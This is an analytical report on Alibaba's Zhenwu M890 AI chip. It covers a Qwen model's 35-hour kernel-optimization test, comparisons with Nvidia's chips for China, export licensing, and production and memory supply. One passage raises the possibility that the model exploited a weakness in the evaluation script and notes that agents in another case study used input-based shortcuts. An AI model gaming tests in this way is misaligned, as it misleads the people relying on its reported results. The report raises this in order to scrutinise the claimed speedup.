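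China AI Dispatch argues that Qwen3.7-Max beat DeepSeek's model because Alibaba's model and chip are adapted to each other, and says that Qwen trained on T-Head hardware. This explanation is weak because training on a chip does not teach a model how to program it, and the Qwen team says the M890 was new to the model. It also does not explain why GLM 5.1, from another company, did far better than Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus. Differences in general coding ability explain the ranking more simply.

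Three models from other companies made the kernel at least three times as fast. This result is more useful to a buyer of the chip because it shows that the original kernel left much of the M890's speed unused.

### What the new kernel was compared with

The Qwen team identifies the baseline as SGLang's official implementation in Triton, an open-source language for writing kernels. A developer writes a Triton kernel once, and a compiler translates it for each type of chip. The Decoder article *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours* also describes the baseline as a Triton reference.

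Alibaba's news page instead reports a tenfold gain over "the chip manufacturer's official version", which would mean a kernel from T-Head. The writer most likely took "official" to refer to the chip's maker rather than to SGLang. The writer may also have misapplied "production-grade", which describes SGLang's operator in the technical account but the new kernel on the news page. The technical account is the better source because it names the software and describes the test.

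T-Head had its own attention software, so the news page's version is possible. Alibaba Cloud's *inference-xpu-pytorch 26.01*, the release notes for the 810E generation, lists T-Head builds of SGLang and vLLM that include FlashAttention, a widely used library of fast attention kernels. SGLang can use several such libraries and by default tries to pick the fastest for the chip, so an M890 customer may not have been running the Triton kernel.

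If the baseline was Triton code, the result shows that general-purpose code ran on the M890 at no more than a tenth of the speed the chip could reach on this task. That problem is common on new hardware, and T-Head's own kernels might already have avoided it. If the baseline was one of T-Head's kernels, the result would be much worse for customers, because the manufacturer's best effort would have reached at most a tenth of the possible speed on an operation that every language model uses.

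TechNode's *Alibaba introduces Qwen3.7-Max as next-gen AI agent model* (2026) gives a third account of the result, a tenfold gain in "inference speed" over the previous version. This mistakes a gain in one kernel for a gain in the whole model. The whole model's speedup depends on how much of its time it spends on attention. Suppose Qwen3-235B-A22B serves one user with 4-bit weights and a 16-bit cache, and the new kernel and the rest of the model both use the full memory bandwidth. Replacing the slow kernel would then make decode about four times as fast with 32,768 tokens of context, but only about 15% faster with 1,000.

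### What a tenfold speedup is worth

A large speedup can come from a very good final kernel or a very poor first one. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (2026), in which AI agents tuned three kernels for another new accelerator, compares both the original and final kernels with the hardware's limit. The original kernels took 4.6, 14.0 and 21.3 times the minimum possible time, and the final ones took 1.11 to 1.25 times the minimum. The average speedup was 9.3 times, close to Qwen's result. The speedups differed mainly because some of the original kernels were much worse than others.

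The choice of baseline matters just as much on Nvidia's chips. LMSYS's *HPC-Ops × SGLang* (2026) reports that a kernel from the Chinese company Tencent ran a mixture-of-experts operation up to 4.21 times as fast as Triton on an H200. Tencent's attention kernel raised a model's total output by only 3.7 to 5.9% over FlashAttention on the same type of chip. The two results measure different things, but they show that general-purpose code is much easier to beat than a well-tuned library.

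The Qwen team could have reported how close its final kernel came to the M890's limit. *AccelOpt* (2025), a system that tunes kernels for Amazon's Trainium chips, does this by dividing the shortest possible running time by the measured one:

share of peak = max(data ÷ memory bandwidth, operations ÷ peak speed) ÷ measured time

Outsiders can't do this calculation because the M890's memory bandwidth and peak speed are undisclosed. The test also gives no absolute speeds, so a kernel that went from 1,000 microseconds to 100 and one that went from 200 to 20 would both count as ten times as fast.

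Even one absolute time would have helped to establish the M890's memory bandwidth. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, one layer's 16-bit cache for 32,768 tokens takes up 67 MB, which a chip can read in 34 microseconds at 2 TB/s or 17 at 4 TB/s. If a kernel read that much from memory in 20 microseconds, the bandwidth would have to be at least 3.4 TB/s.

The model may also have exploited a weakness in the evaluation script. In a separate benchmark on Nvidia's H100, the Qwen team used another company's model to look for cheating, but it does not mention such a check for the M890 run. The risk is real, since some kernels in the case study on the other accelerator used a shortcut based on the test inputs. Still, the steady progress over 35 hours and the other models' gains make it unlikely that cheating explains the whole result.

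The experiment shows that the M890 worked in Alibaba's cloud in May, about three months before Alibaba Cloud began renting it out. The chip ran existing Triton code, and its compiler and profiling tools were good enough for a model to improve a kernel without a manual. The published results include no tests of the chip's 144 GB memory capacity, inter-chip links or FP4 arithmetic, the three features Alibaba recommends for agents.

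### The state of the software

A customer needs dozens of fast kernels, and attention is only one of them. Alibaba Cloud's release notes from early 2026 show progress and gaps in T-Head's software. The notes cover the 810E, so the M890 may not have all the same gaps.

In Alibaba's own tests, which limited how long users had to wait, the new release raised an 810E machine's output on DeepSeek-R1 by 10% at 16 bits and 18% at INT8. According to the notes, several compressed formats, including MXFP4, run poorly in T-Head's versions of vLLM because T-Head had not adapted the necessary kernel, and INT8 is the recommended alternative. The M890's native FP4 arithmetic will help only if T-Head supplies kernels that use it.

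Some of the listed faults would affect agents directly. In one version of vLLM, Qwen3.5 models could fail at random when using multi-token prediction, and they failed accuracy tests when tool calling was on. T-Head described its support for these models as partial, and the standard version of vLLM did not support them at the time.

T-Head released its software stack as open source in July, so customers can inspect and repair more of this code themselves. T-Head also publishes its own copies of PyTorch, vLLM, SGLang and FlashAttention. These take work to maintain, because T-Head has to bring in each improvement from the original projects and check that it runs well on its chips.

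The kernel experiment suggests that moving developers away from CUDA still involves a lot of technical work, although TNW's *Alibaba open-sources its AI chip software stack at WAIC* calls the difficulty "less technical than habitual". SGLang's code ran on the M890 but needed 35 hours of work to run well, so Alibaba Cloud's August statement that customers' code runs unchanged is little evidence of how fast it runs. AI agents could help T-Head close this gap faster than its engineers could alone, but the work on the other accelerator shows that its competitors can use agents in the same way.

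Nobody outside Alibaba appears to have published a benchmark of the M890 by early December 2026. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* noted after the launch that the kernel result came from an internal test and had not been independently confirmed. Two measurements on a rented chip would provide much of the missing data. The time to process a long prompt would indicate how fast the M890 computes in practice, and the rate at which it generates text for a single user would set a lower limit on its memory bandwidth.

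## How the M890 compares with the Nvidia chips meant for China

In news reports about Nvidia's chips in China, "available" can mean that Washington has licensed the export, that Beijing has allowed the import, or that customers have received the chips. When Alibaba announced the M890 on 20 May 2026, Washington had permitted H200 exports to China but Beijing had not permitted the imports, and Nvidia had earned nothing from licensed H200 sales there. By early December some H200s had arrived, but Nvidia had stopped sending more.

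### What Chinese companies could buy

The H20 was for a time the most advanced accelerator Nvidia could sell in China. On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the chip there. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 stock and purchase commitments, almost as much as the $4.6 billion of H20s it sold that quarter (Nvidia, 2025).

Washington began issuing licences that summer and planned to take 15% of the revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia still sold no H20s to China in the quarter that ended in July. The company estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the next quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. It sold about $50 million worth because of geopolitics and stronger competition in China, according to VectorShift's summary of the November 2025 earnings call.

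In May 2026, Nvidia (2026) assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China, including the H20, for the following quarter. In November 2026, it announced a halt to licensed shipments of its Hopper chips, which include the H20 and the H200. Chinese companies still have the H20s they bought earlier.

The RTX Pro 6000D is a less powerful chip that Nvidia derived from a workstation graphics card and designed to stay below the American licensing limits. However, the Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to stop testing and ordering it. Nvidia's forecasts in May, August and November 2026 all assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China, which suggests that it expected no significant sales of this chip either. The B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips that was planned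 for China, still has no licence because Washington never agreed to the sale of advanced Blackwell chips there, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

The H200 is the most powerful Nvidia accelerator that Washington has licensed for China. According to Financial Express, the January 2026 rule lets Nvidia ship China at most half as many H200s as it ships to American customers, and requires a third party to test the chips in the United States. Because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, they must be imported into the United States for testing, which incurs a 25% tariff.

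On the day the M890 launched in May, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors on the company's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that Washington had approved licences, but that Nvidia had no revenue from them and was uncertain whether China would let any of the chips in. Washington had by then cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not yet formally approved imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). Alibaba, which makes the M890, was one of the companies cleared to buy the H200.

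Reported approvals for Chinese companies to buy H200s far exceeded deliveries. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* cites an earlier Reuters report that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had approval to buy more than 400,000 of the chips, but does not specify which government gave it. In July, the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

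Larger shipments arrived in August. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. James (2026) wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China was approving imports case by case. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Chinese companies can use such chips in foreign data centres, but on 16 November the Trump administration moved to curb chip sales to data centres abroad that plan to give Chinese companies remote access.

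Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its revenue. That figure includes products other than the H200, and it doesn't reliably indicate how many chips reached the mainland. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which cites Reuters. Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 gives $4,000 per chip, far less than an H200 costs, so the quarter's sales can't have included most of those chips. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each.

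On 17 November, Kress, then interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Jensen Huang, who returned as chief executive six days later, has long supported such sales. In a statement to Congress on 1 December, he argued that banning all of them would push China to build up its own industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Nvidia had not announced a restart by early December. Even if it resumes shipments, a buyer will need Beijing's permission.

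### The chips side by side

The table compares the M890 with the H20 and the H200. The Nvidia figures are the company's own ratings, and the H200's are for the version used in eight-chip servers. An empty cell means Alibaba has not published the figure. The M890's computing speeds are the estimates derived earlier from the unconfirmed report of 0.6 petaFLOPS.

| | Zhenwu M890 | Nvidia H20 | Nvidia H200 |
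|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 144 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory type | | HBM3 | HBM3e |
| Memory bandwidth | | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Inter-chip bandwidth | 800 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Dense FP16 speed, teraFLOPS | 300 to 600 (estimate) | 148 | 989 |
| Dense FP8 speed, teraFLOPS | 570 to 1,130 (estimate) | 296 | 1,979 |
| Native FP4 | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum power | | 400 W | 700 W |

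The RTX Pro 6000D is a lower-class chip that uses GDDR7, the memory found in graphics cards, instead of high-bandwidth memory. It exchanges data with other chips over PCIe rather than NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between accelerators. Its Blackwell design supports the 4-bit format FP4, which the H20 and H200 lack. That helps with models small enough to fit on one card, but the slow links make the chip a poor choice for a large model spread over many cards.

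The M890's lead over the H200 in memory capacity is too small to matter much. The H200 also has 144 GB, in six 24 GB stacks, but Nvidia makes only 141 GB usable. The M890's 48 GB lead over the H20 matters more. Two H20s running Qwen3-235B-A22B with 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache would have room for four coding agents at the median context of 119,000 tokens, while two M890s or two H200s would have room for eleven. These figures allow the same share of memory for software as the earlier calculation.

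### Links inside and outside the server

The M890's inter-chip bandwidth is 11% lower than that of the Nvidia chips, assuming that both companies count traffic in both directions. The number of chips that can communicate at that speed matters more. An H200 server normally connects eight chips this way. Traffic to other servers uses the data-centre network, typically at 400 gigabits per second (50 GB/s) each way for each chip, which is a ninth of the rate at which an H200 can send data to another chip in the same server.

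T-Head's switch connects up to 64 M890s at full bandwidth. The 4-bit version of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model needs 16 chips in vLLM's layout. Sixteen M890s would fit in one such group, and each could send data to any of the others at 400 GB/s. Sixteen H200s would take up two servers, so each could send data at 450 GB/s to the seven other chips in its server but at only 50 GB/s to the eight in the other server.

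This advantage disappears for models that fit on eight chips or fewer. It shrinks if software keeps most of the traffic within each server, for example through pipeline parallelism. But for the largest models, the M890's links may be better than the H200's, despite the lower number in the table.

### Computing speed and power

The M890 probably has two to four times the H20's FP16 speed but only 30 to 61% of the H200's, so an operator would need 1.6 to 3.3 M890s to match one H200 in this format. The FP8 estimates give similar ratios.

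These differences are most noticeable when an agent's cache is lost. Rebuilding 120,000 tokens of context for the 70-billion-parameter Llama at FP16 takes at least 114 seconds on an H20 and 17 on an H200, compared with the 28 to 56 calculated earlier for an M890. Processing the 875 new tokens of a median coding step takes 0.8 seconds on the H20 and about 0.1 on the H200. The H20 is therefore noticeably slow even when the cache is intact, while the M890 and the H200 differ by a few tenths of a second.

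American export rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak dense speed in teraFLOPS multiplied by the number of bits in each number. After Washington decided to allow the H200, Cao in the South China Morning Post cited a Bernstein Research report that put the chip's TPP at 15,832, higher than that of any Chinese AI chip then on the market. That is exactly eight times Nvidia's dense FP8 rating of 1,979 teraFLOPS. By the same method, the H20's TPP is 2,368. The M890's is between 4,800 and 9,600 if the FP16 estimate is right, so its launch probably didn't change Bernstein's ranking.

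The chips' efficiency can't be compared without knowing the M890's power consumption. At FP16 the H200 delivers 1.4 teraFLOPS per watt and the H20 about 0.4. To match the H200's efficiency, the M890 could draw no more than about 210 watts if its speed is 300 teraFLOPS, or 425 watts if it is 600. A less efficient chip can still be worth buying where electricity is cheap or H200s are unavailable, but a data centre with a fixed power supply would get less computing from it.

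### What native FP4 adds

FP4 support is the only feature in the table that the M890 has and both Nvidia chips lack. The Nvidia chips can still save memory by storing weights in 4 bits, so native FP4 helps most when arithmetic limits speed, during prefill or when many users share a chip.

Tests on Nvidia's newer B200, which supports FP4, suggest that the gain from FP4 can be large. The research firm SemiAnalysis ran a model with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, at speeds of 30 to 90 tokens a second per user. Compared with native FP4 on the B200, 4-bit integer weights cost 2.45 to 2.74 times as much per token on the same chip and 2.71 to 2.95 times as much on an H200. With integer weights on both chips, the B200 would have been only about a tenth cheaper per token than the H200, so most of its advantage came from FP4.

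Part of that gain may come from the B200 having better software for FP4 than for 4-bit integers, and M890 customers depend on T-Head's kernels instead of Nvidia's. The M890's estimated FP4 speed of 1,100 to 2,200 teraFLOPS is 3.7 to 7.4 times the H20's FP8 speed, but only 0.6 to 1.1 times the H200's. The M890 would therefore be faster than an H200 running at eight bits only if its true speed is near the top of the estimated range. The H200 would also lose less accuracy, because it could use eight bits for each number instead of four.

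### The missing memory bandwidth

How fast a chip writes text depends mainly on its memory bandwidth, so none of these figures shows which chip is fastest at it. The H20, for example, has 15% of the H200's FP16 arithmetic speed but 83% of its memory bandwidth, and it can write almost as fast for a single user.

The M890's bandwidth depends on the number of memory stacks and the speed of each, and its capacity hints at the number. Its 144 GB would fit six stacks of 24 GB, as in the H200, and the 810E's 96 GB would fit six stacks of 16 GB, but T-Head has not confirmed the number of stacks. The speed of each stack depends on the generation of memory and on how fast T-Head runs it. Nvidia's A100 gets about 0.4 TB/s from each stack of HBM2e, and the H100 gets 0.67 TB/s from each stack of HBM3, which can reach 0.82 TB/s.

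The table applies these speeds to a six-stack M890 and shows the limit for eleven coding agents that share two chips and use the same Qwen model as above.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Tokens per second for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| M890 with HBM2e at the A100's speed | 2.4 TB/s | 25 |
| M890 with HBM3 at the H100's speed | 4.0 TB/s | 42 |
| M890 with HBM3 at its maximum speed | 4.9 TB/s | 51 |
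| H200 | 4.8 TB/s | 50 |

The M890 could therefore generate text half as fast as the H200 or just as fast. Its memory bandwidth could be 40% lower than the H20's 4.0 TB/s or 23% higher. If Mujtaba and Peddie are right that the M890 uses HBM3, its bandwidth probably falls between the H20's and the H200's.

The M890 might read prompts much faster than an H20 but write answers more slowly, in which case the faster chip for an agent's step would depend on the step. For one user of the 70-billion-parameter Llama with 8-bit weights, writing a median 214 tokens takes at least 3.7 seconds on an H20 and 6.2 seconds on an M890 with 2.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, not counting the time spent reading the cache. The M890 would save only 0.4 to 0.6 seconds by reading the 875 new tokens faster. If the cache had been lost, it would save about a minute or more and finish well ahead.

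### Nvidia's chips outside China

The B200, from the Blackwell generation, has 192 GB of memory, 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 2,500 dense teraFLOPS at 16 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Its computing speed is about four to eight times the M890's estimated speed. Nvidia has since moved on to the Rubin generation, which brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

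### What the analysts concluded

Analysts' verdicts on the M890 differ partly because they compared it with different chips. Myron Xie of SemiAnalysis said the Zhenwu line trails the leading Western chips in computing, memory and bandwidth. Alibaba's figures confirm this for memory capacity and inter-chip bandwidth, since the M890 has three-quarters of the B200's memory and less than half its inter-chip bandwidth. Alibaba did not disclose the M890's computing speed or memory bandwidth, so Xie's view on those has to be an inference. It is a safe one for computing speed, because even the highest estimate for the M890 is less than half the B200's speed. It is probably right for memory bandwidth too, since six stacks of HBM3 would give the M890 at most 61% of the B200's.

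Brady Wang of Counterpoint Research compared the M890 with the H200 instead. Analytics Insight's *Alibaba Launches Zhenwu M890 AI Chip to Boost China’s Domestic Market* reports that he thinks the M890 can't truly compete with the H200 in raw computing power but can be a credible replacement in China. His view of its computing power agrees with the speed estimates, but it may be no better supported than they are, because Alibaba had published no FLOPS figure.

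The Register was more generous, suggesting that the M890 might rival the H200. It does in memory capacity and nearly does in inter-chip bandwidth, the two figures readers could compare at the launch, but it is probably much slower at computing. In the Register's report on the launch, *Alibaba just admitted it’s struggling to keep up with rival chipmakers*, Sharwood (2026) calls the accelerator "decent" but notes that Alibaba gave little detail about its performance.

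The second half of Wang's verdict is harder to judge from specifications, because a replacement doesn't have to equal the original. It has to run the same models at an acceptable speed and cost, and customers have to be able to get it. The M890 has enough memory for any model that fits on an H200. Its cost relative to the H200 is unknown without a price, and a buyer may need two or three M890s to match the computing speed of one H200.

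Wang's case has become stronger on availability since May. A Chinese company that wanted H200s in December 2026 needed a licence from Washington, permission from Beijing and a decision by Nvidia to resume shipments. Beijing also bars foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, so the M890 competes there only with other Chinese chips. Analytics Insight quotes Leonid Mironov of the research firm Gavekal, who thinks Nvidia is unlikely to remain a long-term supplier across all of China. The M890 therefore doesn't need to outperform the H200 to attract many buyers, provided T-Head can make enough chips to supply them.

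## Production, sales and use since the launch

Alibaba reports a single shipment total for T-Head's AI chips, which does not show how many M890s it has made or sold. The latest total, 560,000 chips, dates from May 2026, about three months before Alibaba Cloud began renting out the M890. Since August, Alibaba has said the chip is in commercial use and shipments are rising, but its chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave no shipment figure in his prepared remarks on the August and November results.

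### What the totals count

The February figures come from Alibaba's March earnings call, as transcribed on the brokerage site moomoo.

| Date of the count | AI chips shipped | External customers |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 470,000 | more than 400 |
| May 2026 | 560,000 | more than 400 |
| Early August 2026 | no new figure | more than 650 |

The 90,000 chips added between February and May were probably mostly 810Es, although Alibaba already had some M890s in its own cloud by May.

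"Shipped" here mostly means that T-Head supplied the chips to Alibaba Cloud, which uses them itself or rents them out. In February, more than 60% of the chips, or at least 282,000, served external customers. That is about 700 chips per customer, but this average is not very informative because a company that rents one machine for a week may be counted the same as a carmaker that rents thousands of chips all year.

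The 560,000 figure is now old. Bloomberg was still using it in September, along with the figure of 400 customers, according to *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip*. It appeared again in November in IT之家's *阿里巴巴 CEO 吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥芯片训练下一代模型* (2026). Alibaba says supply has grown since August, so the unchanged total more likely means that no new figure has been disclosed than that shipments have stopped. Bloomberg applied the figure to the Zhenwu family, while IT之家 applied it to all of T-Head's AI chips, which include the older Hanguang line.

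Alibaba's publications conflict over which chips account for the 650 customers. Alibaba Group's *Alibaba’s Full-Stack AI Accelerates Monetization with 22-Quarter-High Cloud Growth* attributes them all to the M890, as does the headline of a Taiwanese news report from August. But Alibaba Group's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), a stock exchange filing, attributes them to "the Zhenwu chips, including Zhenwu M890". The filing is more believable because the count dates from early August, when Alibaba Cloud was only starting to rent out the M890, and the older chips already had more than 400 customers.

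### From mass production to commercial use

On the day of the launch in May, an Alibaba executive said that T-Head's GPUs had reached "scaled mass production". This is not evidence that the M890 was in mass production at the time, because the statement would have been true even if only the 810E was. Alibaba had used the same phrase on its March call, two months before it announced the M890. The Next Web nevertheless treated the May statement as an unusual disclosure about the new chip's production.

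Wu told investors on 20 August that Alibaba Cloud had recently launched an M890 supernode "at commercial scale" and that he expected supply to keep growing in the second half of the year, according to the transcript in StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2026). A supernode is a group of closely linked accelerators that work as one large machine. Wu also said that two models with more than 2 trillion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, were already running on the supernode for external customers.

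This is the best evidence that the M890 does the kind of work Alibaba recommends it for, because both models are large and customers can use them to run agents. It does not show how many chips Alibaba uses. In the layout described earlier, one copy of the 4-bit Qwen model needs 16 chips, so Alibaba could offer both models with a few dozen M890s or many thousands. Alibaba could also be running part of either service on other hardware.

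Wu said on the November call that shipments of the M890 supernode had risen steadily since August and that the supernode was now in commercial use at scale, according to 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会* (2026). "At scale" has no fixed meaning, and Alibaba had used nearly the same words in August. Wu also said that the Qwen team was training its next model on T-Head's chips and that Alibaba's model service ran inference on Chinese chips, but did not name the M890 in either case.

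Sean (2026) argues in the investment newsletter *Alibaba Cloud* that Alibaba's own chips will not ship in volume until 2027. That can't be true of the whole family, which had reached hundreds of thousands of chips by February. It may be true if "volume" means enough to replace the foreign chips Alibaba can no longer rely on. Wu expected cloud revenue growth to slow from 53% to between 30% and 45% in the next financial year, partly because of new American rules on overseas computing. That forecast suggests the M890 will not make up the shortfall in time.

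### The "second-generation" chip

Wu also said in August that a "second-generation" T-Head chip would tape out and enter production in the second half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production* (2026). At tape-out, the designer sends the finished chip design to the foundry, the company that will manufacture it. The foundry makes masks from the design, uses them to print circuits onto silicon wafers, and delivers the first chips for testing. If the tests reveal a serious fault, the designer has to correct the design and may have to pay for new masks before mass production.

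Wu was probably referring to the Zhenwu V900, which Alibaba unveiled a month later. It fits Wu's description well: a chip with more computing power and faster links, suitable for training large models. Wu can't have meant the M890, because Alibaba was already renting it out and it must have taped out long before.

According to 第一财经's *吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥上训练下一代模型* (2026), Wu presented a roadmap in November with three GPU generations: the M890 in 2026, the V900 in 2027 and the J900 in 2028. The V900 is the second generation on this roadmap, but would be the third if the earlier 810E were counted. HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會｜擬下調算力目標及資本開支 押注平頭哥國產算力* (2026) calls the M890 itself "third-generation", apparently by misreading the same roadmap.

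### The V900 and the roadmap

| | Zhenwu M890 | Zhenwu V900 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 144 GB | 216 GB |
| Inter-chip bandwidth | 800 GB/s | 1,200 GB/s |
| Claimed performance | 3 times the 810E | 3 times the M890 |
| Date on the May roadmap | second quarter of 2026 | third quarter of 2027 |
| Unveiled | May 2026 | September 2026 |
| Available to customers | August 2026 | first quarter of 2027 (planned) |

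Wu said in November that the new threefold claim referred to computing performance, which made it slightly clearer than the old one, but gave no number format. If the comparison uses the same format for both chips, the V900 would deliver 900 to 1,800 dense teraFLOPS at FP16, based on the M890's estimated 300 to 600. That is about 0.9 to 1.8 times the H200's performance.

The extra memory may matter more for agents. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama stored in MXFP4, a V900 could hold six median Deep Research sessions at their peak memory use, compared with three on an M890. The V900 can hold twice as many with only 50% more memory because the model's weights take up the same space on both chips. These figures don't account for the memory the software needs.

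Alibaba now plans to start mass production of the V900 two quarters before the date on the May roadmap. The roadmap dates may refer to announcements, however, since the M890's date matches its announcement in May rather than the start of rentals in August. If so, Alibaba announced the V900 a full year early.

The new date leaves little time to fix problems. If the V900 had not taped out when Wu spoke on 20 August, T-Head had just over seven months to receive the first chips, test them and start mass production before the end of March. A fault that required new masks could easily take several of those months. Wu does not expect V900 clusters to be in commercial use at scale until the second quarter of 2027.

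If T-Head keeps to this schedule, the M890 will have been its best available chip for less than eight months. The M890 could stay in use after that, since Alibaba still uses the 810E. But T-Head may have to divide its manufacturing capacity and memory supply between the M890 and the V900, which gives it a reason to limit M890 output once the V900 is ready.

According to Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026), Wu plans for Alibaba to give its own model development and close partners priority for T-Head's flagship chips. For inference, Alibaba intends to buy more types of chip, including some from other Chinese producers. Agents mostly need inference, so many of those on Alibaba Cloud may run on neither the M890 nor the V900.

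### The foundry

The available reports do not establish who makes the M890. In September, Bloomberg reported that it was unclear whether Alibaba worked with SMIC, China's largest foundry. The Next Web claimed, without citing a source, that Chinese foundries can make the chip, but a foundry outside China could still be making it. American export controls largely prevent Chinese companies from hiring TSMC in Taiwan to make advanced AI chips, which makes a Chinese foundry more likely.

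If the foundry is SMIC, T-Head has to compete for limited capacity with other customers, including Huawei. The number of chips it gets also depends on yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. T-Head has not published the size of the M890's die, but about 64 large AI processors of 800 square millimetres each fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. Making 100,000 working chips of that size would take about 3,100 wafers at a yield of 50% and about 6,250 at 25%. Raising the yield from 25% to 50% would therefore double T-Head's output without any new factory space.

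### The memory

Memory could limit supply even if the foundry had spare capacity. The M890 very likely uses HBM, most of which is made by SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The US government restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. T-Head may be using stacks that it or its suppliers bought before then, or memory from a Chinese producer such as CXMT, which has been developing HBM. A stockpile would eventually run out, while Chinese production could grow.

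The M890's large memory suits it to agents but also makes it more vulnerable to an HBM shortage. Equipping 560,000 chips with 96 GB each, as in the 810E, takes about 54 million GB of HBM. The same amount would equip only 373,000 M890s or 249,000 V900s. The chips may need different generations of HBM, so T-Head might not be able to move memory from one to another.

There are signs of shortage, though none is specific to the M890. Alibaba attributed part of the rise in its June-quarter capital spending to higher prices for "a broad range of chip components". In September, Wu said that shortages across the data-centre supply chain were limiting how fast Alibaba could add computing capacity. According to HK01, he expects computing capacity in China to be scarcest in 2027 and 2028, and domestic supply to expand after that.

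### The accounts and the planned listing

Alibaba's accounts are a poor guide to M890 sales because the company has reported T-Head and its cloud division as one segment, AI Cloud and Compute Services, since the June quarter. A chip that T-Head supplies to Alibaba Cloud adds to the segment's external revenue only when a customer pays to use it.

Alibaba's revenue from AI-related products rose about 45%, from 12.4 billion yuan in the June quarter to 17.9 billion in the September quarter. M890 rentals began during the September quarter and may have contributed. But the figure also includes applications, rentals of other chips and fees for using models, so it could have risen as much without any contribution from the M890. In its November results, Alibaba Group (2026) also distinguished recurring cloud revenue from "compute equipment solutions", a category it did not tie to any particular chip.

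T-Head has annual revenue of 10 billion yuan, or about $1.5 billion, according to VectorShift's summary of the March call. The price per chip can't be calculated from this figure and the 470,000 chips shipped, because the shipments had built up over several years and T-Head also sells server processors and storage controllers. Wu said in November that designing chips and models together would keep lowering the cost of computing, but he gave no cost for the M890.

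T-Head's planned listing could eventually provide better figures. According to CNA, the company applied confidentially to the Hong Kong exchange on 11 September, and Alibaba disclosed the application on 10 November but had not settled the size or structure of the offering. The Standard's *Alibaba's chip unit T-Head eyes US$3 billion Hong Kong IPO in 2027* (2026) cites a report that T-Head hopes to raise $2 billion to $3 billion in 2027. IT之家 reports outside valuations of $20 billion to $62 billion, a very wide range for a company that has already shipped more than half a million chips.

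Because the application is confidential, investors can't yet use it to check M890 volumes, customers or costs. A Hong Kong prospectus normally discloses how much a company buys from its largest suppliers and sells to its largest customers. T-Head's prospectus would therefore show how far the company depends on Alibaba and on any single foundry. It might not name the foundry, since companies often identify suppliers only by letter.
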